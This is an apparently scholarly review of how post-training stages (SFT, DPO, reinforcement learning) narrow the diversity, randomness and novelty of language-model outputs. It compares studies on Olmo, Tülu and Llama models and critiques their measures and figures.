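Training can reduce diversity by removing errors, such as different wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem, and this improves the model. To estimate how much of the decline in diversity came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance twice for six tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen outputs and once over only the correct ones. If removing errors caused the whole decline, the distance among correct answers would stay the same.

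The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
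| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The two extremes are IFEval, where almost all the narrowing occurred among answers that met the constraints, and HumanEval, where the base model's variety consisted mostly of programs that failed. The same calculation for Think gives 95% on IFEval, 65% on MBPP and about 70% on each of the three mathematics tasks. Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for IFEval and mathematics, and only 38% for MBPP. The published distances do not support the 38% figure, and instead give MBPP a share close to those of the mathematics tasks.

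The HumanEval result rests on weak data, since the study reports the base model's accuracy on that task as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Measures designed for code also show a difference between the two programming tasks. One compares the syntax trees of correct programs and gives a higher score when their structures differ more. Between the base model and Think, this score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval, but from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP.

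Comparing only correct answers introduces its own bias. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice in sixteen attempts, and only 23% of the base model's answers to MATH-Geometry were correct. The base model's diversity score therefore comes mainly from easier problems, which probably have fewer distinct solutions. If so, the table understates how diverse its correct answers would be across the full set, and so understates the narrowing.

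After this filtering, Think's largest loss of diversity on GSM8K still occurs during SFT, when the distance among correct answers falls from 0.135 to 0.060. It then falls to 0.049 after DPO. On the two MATH tasks, Instruct still loses more diversity during DPO than during SFT.

Majority voting over several sampled answers improves accuracy less when a model's correct answers are less diverse. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared two models with about 49% accuracy on MATH-Algebra, RL-Zero-Math and Think with its reasoning switched off. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, while Think without reasoning gained 7.

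### The disagreement over DPO

Peeperkorn and colleagues came to a different conclusion about two earlier models of the same family, OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2, both with 7 billion parameters. They attributed most of the loss of diversity to DPO. They took 53 story ideas from Reddit, each with at least 50 stories by human writers, and generated 50 stories per idea at temperature 1. To get the base models to write stories, they began each story with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, and they gave the tuned models the same openings.

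Diversity measured separately for each story idea fell at both SFT and DPO and changed little at RLVR. The conclusion about DPO relies on two measures computed over all the stories together, Recall and Mauve, which both fell much more at DPO than at SFT. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the region around at least one generated story in the embedding space. Each region extends to that story's third-nearest generated neighbour. Mauve compares the distributions of generated and human text, and it reflects both quality and diversity.

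Differences in data could reconcile this with the Olmo 3 results. In the Instruct line, DPO removed the most diversity on the tasks where SFT had preserved the most. On CRUXEval, TruthfulQA and the two MATH tasks, Instruct-SFT was at most 10% below the base model, and DPO removed another 42 to 63 points. On the seven tasks where Instruct-SFT was at least 47% below the base model, DPO removed 2 to 15 points. If the SFT data of the older models left stories fairly varied, DPO would have had more diversity to remove.

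But data cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 7B lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's answers without using embeddings. They gave a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt. The score depends on how unpredictable the last answer remains after the other nine, with a discount for implausible text. On 150 general instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total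 drop on these instructions, and a little under two thirds on 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. Recall measures how much of the range of human stories a model covers, whereas the other studies measure how much a model's outputs vary or how many continuations are plausible under the model. SFT could reduce these while DPO reduced coverage.

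Prompt format also affects measured diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model a bare instruction, which it may continue without answering, and gave the tuned models the same instruction in their chat template. The prompt format therefore changes along with the model between base and SFT, but not between SFT and DPO. This probably inflates the loss of diversity they attribute to SFT. Peeperkorn and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using story openings as prompts. They also found that the chat template alone reduces variety, as tuned models generally wrote more varied stories from a plain completion prompt.

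*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeats the branching-factor results for OLMo 2 and adds a series of models with versions trained by DPO and by PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the 2023 summarisation experiments. In this series too, SFT caused the largest drop, and DPO and PPO each caused a further drop of similar size. In most of these comparisons, SFT accounts for the largest loss of variety among answers to the same prompt, but the results at 13 billion parameters and for several Instruct tasks do not fit this pattern.

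### Whether SFT creates the narrowness

A large loss of diversity at SFT could mean that the training data taught the model a narrow set of answers, or that the base model already favoured certain answers and SFT made that tendency more apparent. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for the second explanation. On 100 open-ended requests, they found that answers from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models were already very similar after SFT, and that DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more similar. That comparison did not include a base model, so they ran training experiments on the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

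They fine-tuned it on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they would test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). When they asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the model favoured one comparison for four of the five, although none of these favourites appeared in the training data. They next added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was 1% to 12%. Adding comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, did not lead the model to use them.

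Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one. Their last experiment contradicts the strong version of this claim, because the model learned to use the food metaphor for time after they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. A teacher's habits could recur far more often than that in a set of two million answers from two teachers. Fortier and colleagues' experiments show that some narrowness comes from pretraining, and they report that certain prompts make base models converge without tuning. The explanation based on teachers and data is still possible for Olmo 3.

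### Attempts at repair during generation

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model generates answers, without further training, cannot restore lost diversity. The only fix they tried was to switch off Think's written-out reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning block, so that the model went straight to its final answer. If the reasoning had been making the answers similar, removing it should have made them more diverse.

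The study reports that switching off the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, but its figures show some recovery on summaries. On TL;DR the embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model, and on XSum from 0.092 to 0.167, against 0.451. The summaries also got worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the share that GPT-4.1 mini preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries. On most other tasks the distance barely moved, and on HumanEval it fell by half. Switching off the reasoning is a poor way to restore diversity, but this result is little evidence about other methods. The study did not try higher temperatures for the tuned models, different prompts or changes to how the software picks tokens.

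Peeperkorn and colleagues tried the last of these with a method they call conformative decoding. At each step, the tuned model first selects its nucleus of likely tokens, with $p=0.95$. The method then averages the two models' log-probabilities for those tokens and rescales:

$$p(x)\propto\sqrt{p_{tuned}(x)\,p_{base}(x)}.$$

Suppose the tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them equal probabilities. The mixture assigns them 0.75 and 0.25. If the tuned model had given them 0.96 and 0.04, the second token would have fallen outside the nucleus, and mixing in the base model could not have restored it.

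This significantly increased diversity among stories written for the same idea in four of the five models tested. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose variety in word sequences fell. Recall and Mauve rose for all five, and the method did not reduce Precision, the share of generated stories that fall within the range of the human ones. The gains were modest, and the method requires the base model's weights and enough compute to run two models at once.

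## Counting only the good outputs

A base model's outputs can differ from one another just because many of them are bad. In the Olmo 3 comparison, much of the narrowing remained among correct answers alone. But someone who samples a model repeatedly may care more about how many different good answers it produces in a given number of attempts.

In an invented example, a base model and its tuned version each write 16 suggestions for a school fundraiser. Eight of the base model's outputs are junk, all different. The other eight are usable and contain four distinct ideas, each appearing twice. All 16 of the tuned model's outputs are usable, and they contain five distinct ideas. The base model has more distinct outputs than the tuned model when junk is included (12 against 5), but fewer when only usable outputs are counted (4 against 5).

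The tuned model's lead in the second count does not mean that its usable outputs differ more from each other. It produced five ideas in 16 usable outputs, while the base model produced four in eight. Comparing ideas per output would be unfair to the tuned model, because later draws from any model tend to repeat earlier ones. Comparing pairs of outputs removes the effect of sample size. Two usable outputs chosen at random contain different ideas 86% of the time for the base model and 85% of the time for the tuned model, if the tuned model's five ideas are spread as evenly as possible. The tuned model therefore looks much less varied, slightly more varied or equally varied, depending on what one counts.

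### Programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, use the term effective semantic diversity for the count of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of attempts:

$$D_{eff}=\frac{\text{distinct meanings among the valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}.$$

In the fundraiser example, this gives 4/16 = 0.25 for the base model and 5/16 ≈ 0.31 for the tuned one.

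The researchers tested it mainly on computer programs, because a machine can check both validity and meaning. They adapted 108 competitive-programming problems, keeping the input description and removing the task itself. One prompt describes sets of four real numbers and requests a function that processes them, without specifying what to compute. One program might print the sum of the numbers and another the largest. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, and the researchers ran every program on at least ten test inputs for each problem. A program is valid if it runs without error and produces an output for every input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if their outputs match on all the inputs, even if their code differs.

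Shypula and colleagues studied 19 models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 7, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The models include the base models, Meta's own assistants, and the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 assistants, whose developers released separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. Tülu 3 also has versions trained with reinforcement learning after DPO. The researchers used three prompt formats and compared models only within the same family and format.

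The table gives their effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the second model in the pair scored higher, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Numbers in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Effective semantic diversity | Variety of word sequences | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
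| Base to SFT | 1.36 | (0.21) | (−0.42) |
| Base to DPO | 1.10 | −1.68 | −2.37 |
| Base to RL | 1.54 | −0.66 | −2.12 |
| SFT to DPO | (0.39) | −0.63 | −1.52 |
| SFT to RL | 2.49 | −1.20 | −2.29 |
| DPO to RL | (−0.14) | −0.78 | (−0.01) |

Preference-tuned models therefore score lower than base models on the usual measures and higher on effective semantic diversity. Each score behind the table is one model's average under one prompt format, so an effect size of 1.54 describes how clearly the two groups of models separate. It cannot be converted into a number of extra programs.

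Shypula and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning (RL) in particular improves on SFT. But their comparison of SFT with RL includes only Tülu 3 models, while their comparison of SFT with DPO also includes the older Tülu 2. When they compare DPO and RL directly, effective diversity does not differ significantly. The large gain from SFT to RL could therefore come mostly from Tülu 3's DPO stage and its data. In a second version of the experiment, where a valid program also had to output a list of fewer than 1,000 integers, the DPO models scored slightly but significantly higher than the RL models.

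Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models, which agrees with the narrowing among Olmo 3's correct answers. The preference-tuned models were still more diverse overall because more of their programs ran.

Validity is also easy to achieve. A program that prints the first number plus one and a program that prints it plus two are both valid, and they count as different in meaning. A model that wrote 32 such variations would get a perfect score, although few people would call them diverse.

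### Whether the result carries over to prose

No test run can decide whether a story is valid. For prose, Shypula and colleagues relied on GPT-4.1 mini to score the quality of each text and the similarity of pairs of texts. They used ten prompts each for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming. In one version of the measure, texts have to pass a quality cut-off before they count. In another, the score for a pair of texts is the judged difference multiplied by both quality scores:

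$$d(a,b)=\text{difference}(a,b)\times\text{quality}(a)\times\text{quality}(b).$$

The following averages for prose are for the Llama 3.1 family under the prompt without examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Quality | Judged difference | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 8B Tülu 3, SFT | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8B Tülu 3, DPO | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
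| 8B Tülu 3, RL | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 70B base | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 70B Tülu 3, SFT | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 70B Tülu 3, DPO | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 70B Tülu 3, RL | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

At 8 billion parameters, preference tuning raises quality and lowers variety by amounts that nearly cancel. At 70 billion, the final model scores below both the SFT model and the base model. The RL-trained Tülu 3 models beat their SFT counterparts in four of nine comparisons (three models, each tested with three prompt formats).

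These averages are hard to reconcile with the study's main results for creative writing, which show a large and significant gain from SFT to RL (effect size 2.76). The appendix reports the same comparison with effect sizes of 0.99 for the multiplied score and 0.83 for the cut-off, neither significant. It also reports that preference-tuned models as a group do significantly better than SFT models on argumentative writing, but not on brainstorming, where users presumably want variety most.

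In the appendix, post-trained models score significantly higher than base models on all three prose tasks, but this result also depends on the assistant. In the published averages, Meta's own Llama assistants score below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. Some of these assistants have suspiciously low quality scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets 0.37 under the prompt without examples, barely more than the base model's 0.32, so the prompts may not have suited it.

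With the multiplied score, the outcome also depends on how bad the starting model was. Quality enters twice, so if the judged difference falls from $D_1$ to $D_2$, quality has to rise by a factor of $\sqrt{D_1/D_2}$ to break even. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) measured the variety of news summaries written by Llama 3.1 8B after training on summaries of Reddit posts. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. If the judged difference fell in the same proportion as semantic diversity did from SFT to PPO, quality would have to rise by a factor of about 1.48, which is impossible for a model that already scored above 0.68, because quality cannot exceed 1. Correcting for quality therefore favours tuning most when the starting model writes badly. The same will be true of novelty if only text that is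 both new and good counts.

Any single score also fixes in advance how much lost variety a gain in quality can offset. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) avoids this by pairing 11 measures of diversity with 2 of quality and evaluating the trade-off on each pair. Its method, which combines a base model with its tuned version, beat the alternatives it was tested against on all the semantic measures and most of the lexical ones. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes models that take their first layers from the tuned model and the rest from the base model. Nearly all of these had higher semantic diversity than the tuned model, and in story writing with Qwen 2.5 some exceeded the base model. A developer who wants more variety than the tuned model offers therefore does not have to use the base model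 alone.

### Several answers in one

Effective semantic diversity treats each output as a single item. A tuned model asked for ways to manage time may list eight methods in one answer, while a base model describes one method per answer. The tuned model then looks repetitive across samples, even though each of its answers contains more methods.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity. They took their terms from Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if different views appear across its answers, and Overton pluralism if a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

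One study compared the Llama 2 7B base model with Llama 2 Chat on 434 contested yes-or-no questions (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice (LIMA-OE). Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 0.5. The similarity of two answers was the number of word stems they shared divided by the number of distinct stems in either. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5.

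They also tried the base model with a prompt called URIAL, which contains instructions and three example questions with good answers. The model's weights stay the same, so any change in its outputs comes from the prompt.

| Model | Contested: helpfulness | Contested: similarity | Open-ended: helpfulness | Open-ended: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
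| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 4.94 | 0.34 |

On the open-ended requests, the prompt alone produces more than half of the rise in similarity. Part of the apparent effect of training therefore comes simply from getting a model to answer like an assistant.

Length probably accounts for some of the rest. The chat model's answers to contested questions were about eleven times as long as the base model's. If two answers to a question each used a random tenth of the relevant words, their similarity would be about 0.05. If each used a random half, it would be 0.33, with no change in how the model chooses its words. Length cannot explain all of it, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were much shorter than the chat model's and even more alike, with a similarity of 0.45.

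To find out whether tuning had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues compared each base answer with a chat answer to the same question. GPT-4 judged how much of the base answer's content the chat answer covered. When a base answer contained content that the chat answer lacked, the base answer tended to be unhelpful, and the researchers concluded that the chat model loses little high-quality information.

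The test was not very demanding. Five samples at a low temperature show what a base model usually writes, but would mostly miss an idea that comes up once in a hundred attempts. GPT-4 may also rate an answer as helpful partly because it reads like an assistant's. If so, losing a roughly written answer that contained an unusual idea would not count as a loss.

On the contested questions, most base answers said either yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and more consistently across samples. Lake and colleagues count this as a gain in Overton pluralism. Whether it also improves quality depends on the question. For example, one question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and an answer that treats both sides as reasonable is hardly better than a plain no.

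### Imitating the tuned model with a prompt

Lake and colleagues then asked whether the base model could already write the chat model's answers. They prompted the base model with questions similar to the new one, each paired with the chat model's answer, and in the strongest version added a summary of the answer to be imitated. They sampled five answers and kept the one most similar to the chat model's. On open-ended requests the similarity reached 0.33, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. On contested questions the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, more informative prompts also brought the base model's answers closer to the chat model's.

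Those figures make the base model look better than it is, for two reasons. They compare the best of five imitations with an average pair of chat answers, when the best of five chat answers would be a fairer comparison. The base model also had a summary of the answer in its prompt, so it did not need to come up with the content. The experiment shows that an untuned 7-billion-parameter model can write such an answer when told what to include, but it is weaker evidence that the model would arrive at the same content unaided. Lake and colleagues point out that they tested only English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and that word overlap and GPT-4's judgments are imperfect measures of meaning.

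### One reader, many readers or many samples

Variety across samples doesn't help someone who reads only one answer. That reader needs the one answer to cover a lot, so Lake and colleagues' comparison of content is the right kind of measure here.

Counting only the good outputs can miss a problem that appears when many people each get one answer. Suppose a tuned model gives a thousand schools the same list of five fundraising ideas, with a cake sale at the top. Each school gets a good and varied list, but if most pick the first idea, hundreds of them will hold cake sales. To detect this, a researcher has to compare good answers across users, including which option comes first.

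A user who draws many samples and keeps the best needs to know how many distinct valid outputs a model produces and how much work it takes to find them. A computer can quickly discard broken programs, so a base model that fails half the time may only need twice as many draws. With stories, a person has to read the bad ones to reject them. Shypula and colleagues found that small models, down to 500 million parameters, produced the most distinct valid programs per parameter at 32 draws. They caution that some models might run out of new programs sooner than others with more draws.

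## Random choices, poems and original wording

Someone who asks for a random number wants every number to be equally likely, and someone who asks for a poem may hope for one unlike any they have read. Studies of such requests measure three different properties. An output is unpredictable if an observer who knows the model's probabilities still cannot guess it. In rating studies, it is original if readers judge it to be. It is novel if it differs from existing text.

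### Random numbers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. Three come from the Tülu 3 process: the checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct.

West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, although 7 was the most common. The tuned models gave 7 much more often, and Llama Instruct gave it most of the time. People also choose 7 too often when they try to pick at random, so the preference probably comes from human text, and tuning strengthened it. West and Potts measured the skew with a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the observed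 and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. This statistic was at least roughly ten times as large for the tuned models as for the base models. Among the tuned models, the SFT models were the least skewed.

For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each tuned model's temperature, up to 3, until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still more skewed than the base model's. Some of the added randomness went to tokens that are not valid answers, so the test did not equalise randomness among the eleven numbers.

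When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the totals became much more even. A uniform source averages about 10 on the statistic used here, and higher scores mean less even totals. At 8 billion parameters, the base model scored 13.9 and the tuned models scored between 52.3 and 129.1. At 70 billion, all three Tülu models scored lower (18.3 to 22.9) than the base model (29.2).

But the tuned models achieved this by avoiding repetition. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and all ten differ only about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often produced three repeats, as expected from independent draws, while every tuned model most often produced none. The tuned models' sequences look random to people, who also tend to avoid repeats, but anyone who has seen the first nine numbers can make a good guess at the tenth.

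The number task used essentially one request, and the base and tuned models received it in different formats, so it is weak evidence about other requests.

### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

The games test unpredictability under more varied prompts, because each prompt includes the rounds played so far. In Rock Paper Scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. A model that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, will lose half its rounds to an opponent who always plays paper, win a quarter and tie a quarter, for a net score of −25. Only a model that plays all three moves equally often can expect to break even.

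In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points. A perfectly random hider escapes six times in seven, which scores 71.4.

| Model | Rock Paper Scissors, 8B | Rock Paper Scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
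| Tülu 3, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model has the best score in every column. In Rock Paper Scissors, the SFT model is close behind, so most of the loss between the base and final Tülu models occurs during DPO. In hide and seek, SFT alone worsens the score by more than 40 points. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to the confidence people gain from success. The base models did not show this pattern consistently.

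These scores are another measure of how skewed the models' choices are, not of their skill at strategy. The program wins Rock Paper Scissors about as often as the model plays its most likely move. The tuned models would probably lose less often to a person, who would have to work out their habits from a few rounds of play, while the program already knows them.

West and Potts also plotted the models' scores on these tasks against their scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of standard benchmarks. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse on the tasks that require unpredictability. West and Potts suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between benchmark performance and unpredictability, but they don't report a correlation coefficient.

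The correlation is weak evidence for a trade-off. All the models descend from two base models of one family, and post-training raised their benchmark scores while making them more predictable. That alone produces a negative correlation, even if developers could train a model to be good at both. The comparison by size suggests that the two can improve together. Four of the five models did better in both games at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and larger models usually also score higher on benchmarks.

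### Poems rated by people

For poetry, West and Potts used only the 70-billion-parameter models, which were better at the task. The models wrote four-line poems on everyday topics, and crowdworkers rated poems on four of them: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each topic had five poems each from the base model, Llama Instruct and the final Tülu model. The raters saw two poems at a time and chose one, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and preference. Each of the twelve contests had 60 comparisons, and West and Potts used a statistical model to turn the choices into rankings.

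Poems by the base model won all four contests for originality. The tuned models won all four for pleasantness and three of the four for preference. In the preference contests, the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. A poem's preference rank had almost no correlation with its originality rank (average rank correlation −0.08) and a modest one with its pleasantness rank (0.34). If the people who supply preference data share these tastes, preference tuning will reward poems for being pleasant but hardly at all for being original.

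If each model were equally likely to win, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But each poem was compared only about eight times, and counting winners favours the model whose poems vary most, because its best poem can come first even if its typical poem is no more original than the other models'.

Similarities among the tuned poems may also have affected the ratings. All five of Llama Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and three of its five about coffee begin with "Rich aroma". A rater who judged several pairs would have seen these openings repeatedly and could have marked a poem down for resembling another. The originality ratings may therefore partly measure how similar the answers to a single prompt were.

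West and Potts treat originality as a form of unpredictability, and the base model did best on both. But one result gives only limited support to the other, because an even spread is the correct answer to a request for a random number, and poetry has no equivalent. A model could generate perfect random numbers and still write stale poems. The SFT model would have been a good test of the connection, because it was the least skewed tuned model on single numbers and came second to the base model in three of the four columns above. If unpredictability leads to originality, its poems should have beaten those of the other tuned models, but West and Potts did not include it in the poetry contests.

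The ratings also don't measure novelty, because a rater can't tell whether a poem is copied from one they have never read. The base model's winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power" and reads like nineteenth-century verse. West and Potts would have had to search existing text for its lines to find out whether they were new.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, built a tool for this kind of search. Their Creativity Index estimates how much of a text someone could assemble from passages already on the web. For a minimum length $L$, the tool marks every word that belongs to a run of at least $L$ consecutive words found in a reference corpus. The share of words left unmarked is the text's $L$-uniqueness, $u(L)$, and the index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

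$$CI=\sum_{n\ge L}u(n).$$

For example, the first eight words of a 20-word text might match one web page and the next six another, with no other match of five or more words. At lengths 5 and 6, six of the 20 words are unmarked, a share of 0.3. At lengths 7 and 8, the six-word match is too short to count, so the share rises to 0.6. From length 9 onwards, nothing matches and the share is 1. Over lengths 5 to 10, the index is $0.3+0.3+0.6+0.6+1+1=3.8$, out of a maximum of 6.

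A faster search method let Lu and colleagues use a corpus of 900 million web documents. If a run of eight words occurs in the corpus, so do its last seven words, so the search can continue from there instead of starting again. The number of lookups is therefore at most twice the number of words in the text. A looser version of the index also counts close paraphrases as matches by comparing the embeddings of individual words.

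Lu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by having GPT-3, Llama 2, OLMo and their tuned counterparts write passages of a novel from an opening sentence. The tuned models scored 30.1% lower on average when only exact matches with web text counted, but 8.9% lower when paraphrases counted too. Much of the base models' lead therefore came from rewording text that was already on the web. Lu and colleagues suggest that the tuned models had learned a style of wording that people prefer.

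The index does not measure quality. A base model whose story becomes incoherent will produce many word sequences that nobody has written before, and they all count as creative. Lu and colleagues found that changing the top-p sampling cutoff made no significant difference, but they tested this on ChatGPT. A tuned model usually concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so the cutoff removes little. The cutoff could matter much more for a base model.

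### Unseen wording combined with quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, added a measure of quality. For each output they computed the share $o$ of its n-grams that do not appear in the model's own training data, including the post-training data. They also asked GPT-4o to rate its quality $q$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2oq}{o+q},$$

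which is low whenever either part is low. Gibberish made entirely of unseen sequences gets zero, and so does a fine poem copied from the training data.

The study compared OLMo 7B with OLMo 7B Instruct, which went through SFT and DPO, on three tasks with 250 prompts each: completing a simple children's story, writing a single line of poetry on request, and solving a practical problem by using everyday objects in unusual ways. The base model saw five worked examples before each prompt. The table gives the results for five-word sequences.

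| Task | Unseen share, base | Unseen share, tuned | Quality, base | Quality, tuned | Combined, base | Combined, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.477 | 0.547 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.413 | 0.705 | 0.394 | 0.617 | 0.258 | 0.594 |
| Use of objects | 0.520 | 0.559 | 0.458 | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.560 |

The combined score is calculated for each output and then averaged, so the base model's 0.258 for poetry is far below 0.40, the harmonic mean of its two averages. A seven-word line contains only three five-word sequences, and if all three occur in the training data, the line scores zero however good it is.

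The tuned model did better on every measure, but the increase in unseen wording was large only for poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues note that the poetry task closely resembles the format of instruction tuning. On the other two tasks, the share of unseen wording rose by 0.05 or less, and most of the improvement came from higher quality.

Prompting for novelty had much less effect than tuning. When the researchers asked the tuned model for rare, high-quality output, the unseen share of its poetry rose from 0.705 to 0.715, but quality fell from 0.617 to 0.591. On the problems with objects, both measures fell. Lu and colleagues likewise found that telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference to its Creativity Index.

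### Why the two measures disagree

Lu and colleagues found less unseen wording after tuning, and Padmakumar and colleagues found more. Including quality in the measure does not explain the disagreement, because the unseen share rose by itself. Differences between the models do not fully explain it either, since both comparisons include an OLMo base model and its Instruct version. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference text is responsible. They searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web pages. This would explain the disagreement if the tuned model's phrases are common on the web but rarer in OLMo's training data. Scoring the same outputs against both collections would test this explanation, but neither study did this.

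Which of two texts looks more novel can also depend on whether a measure counts words or sequences. Suppose there are two 100-word texts, one containing a copied passage of 40 words and the other containing ten separate stock phrases of five words each, with everything else unseen. At a minimum match length of five words, Lu and colleagues' method marks 40 words in the first text and 50 in the second, so the first looks more novel. Counting overlapping five-word sequences reverses the ranking. Each text has 96 of these, of which 36 are familiar in the first and ten in the second, so the unseen share is 63% for the first and 90% for the second. The Creativity Index also adds up results for longer minimum lengths, at which the stock phrases no longer count as matches, so its ranking depends on which lengths are included.

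The tasks also differed. Continuing a novel is close to a base model's pretraining, while writing a line of verse on request is closer to what a tuned model has been trained to do. Unseen wording rose only a little in the children's stories, the task most like a novel.

The disagreement has since narrowed. Padmakumar and colleagues revised their study in October 2025 and renamed it *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*. The new version adds the OLMo 2 family and a model with 32 billion parameters. It attributes the benefit of post-training to better quality, whereas the original credited both quality and unseen wording. This is compatible with the Creativity Index result, because a combined score can rise while unseen wording falls. For example, if the unseen share drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and quality rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the combined score rises from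 0.48 to 0.58.

### Unseen words and new ideas

Most unseen word sequences are ordinary. People routinely write new five-word sequences without having a new idea, because so many combinations are possible. In the data that Padmakumar and colleagues used, 60% of the five-word sequences in the reference solutions to the problems with objects did not appear in OLMo's pretraining data. Randomness also produces unseen sequences. When the researchers raised OLMo 7B's temperature from 0.5 to 2, the share of unseen sequences kept rising, but quality eventually fell enough to lower the combined score.

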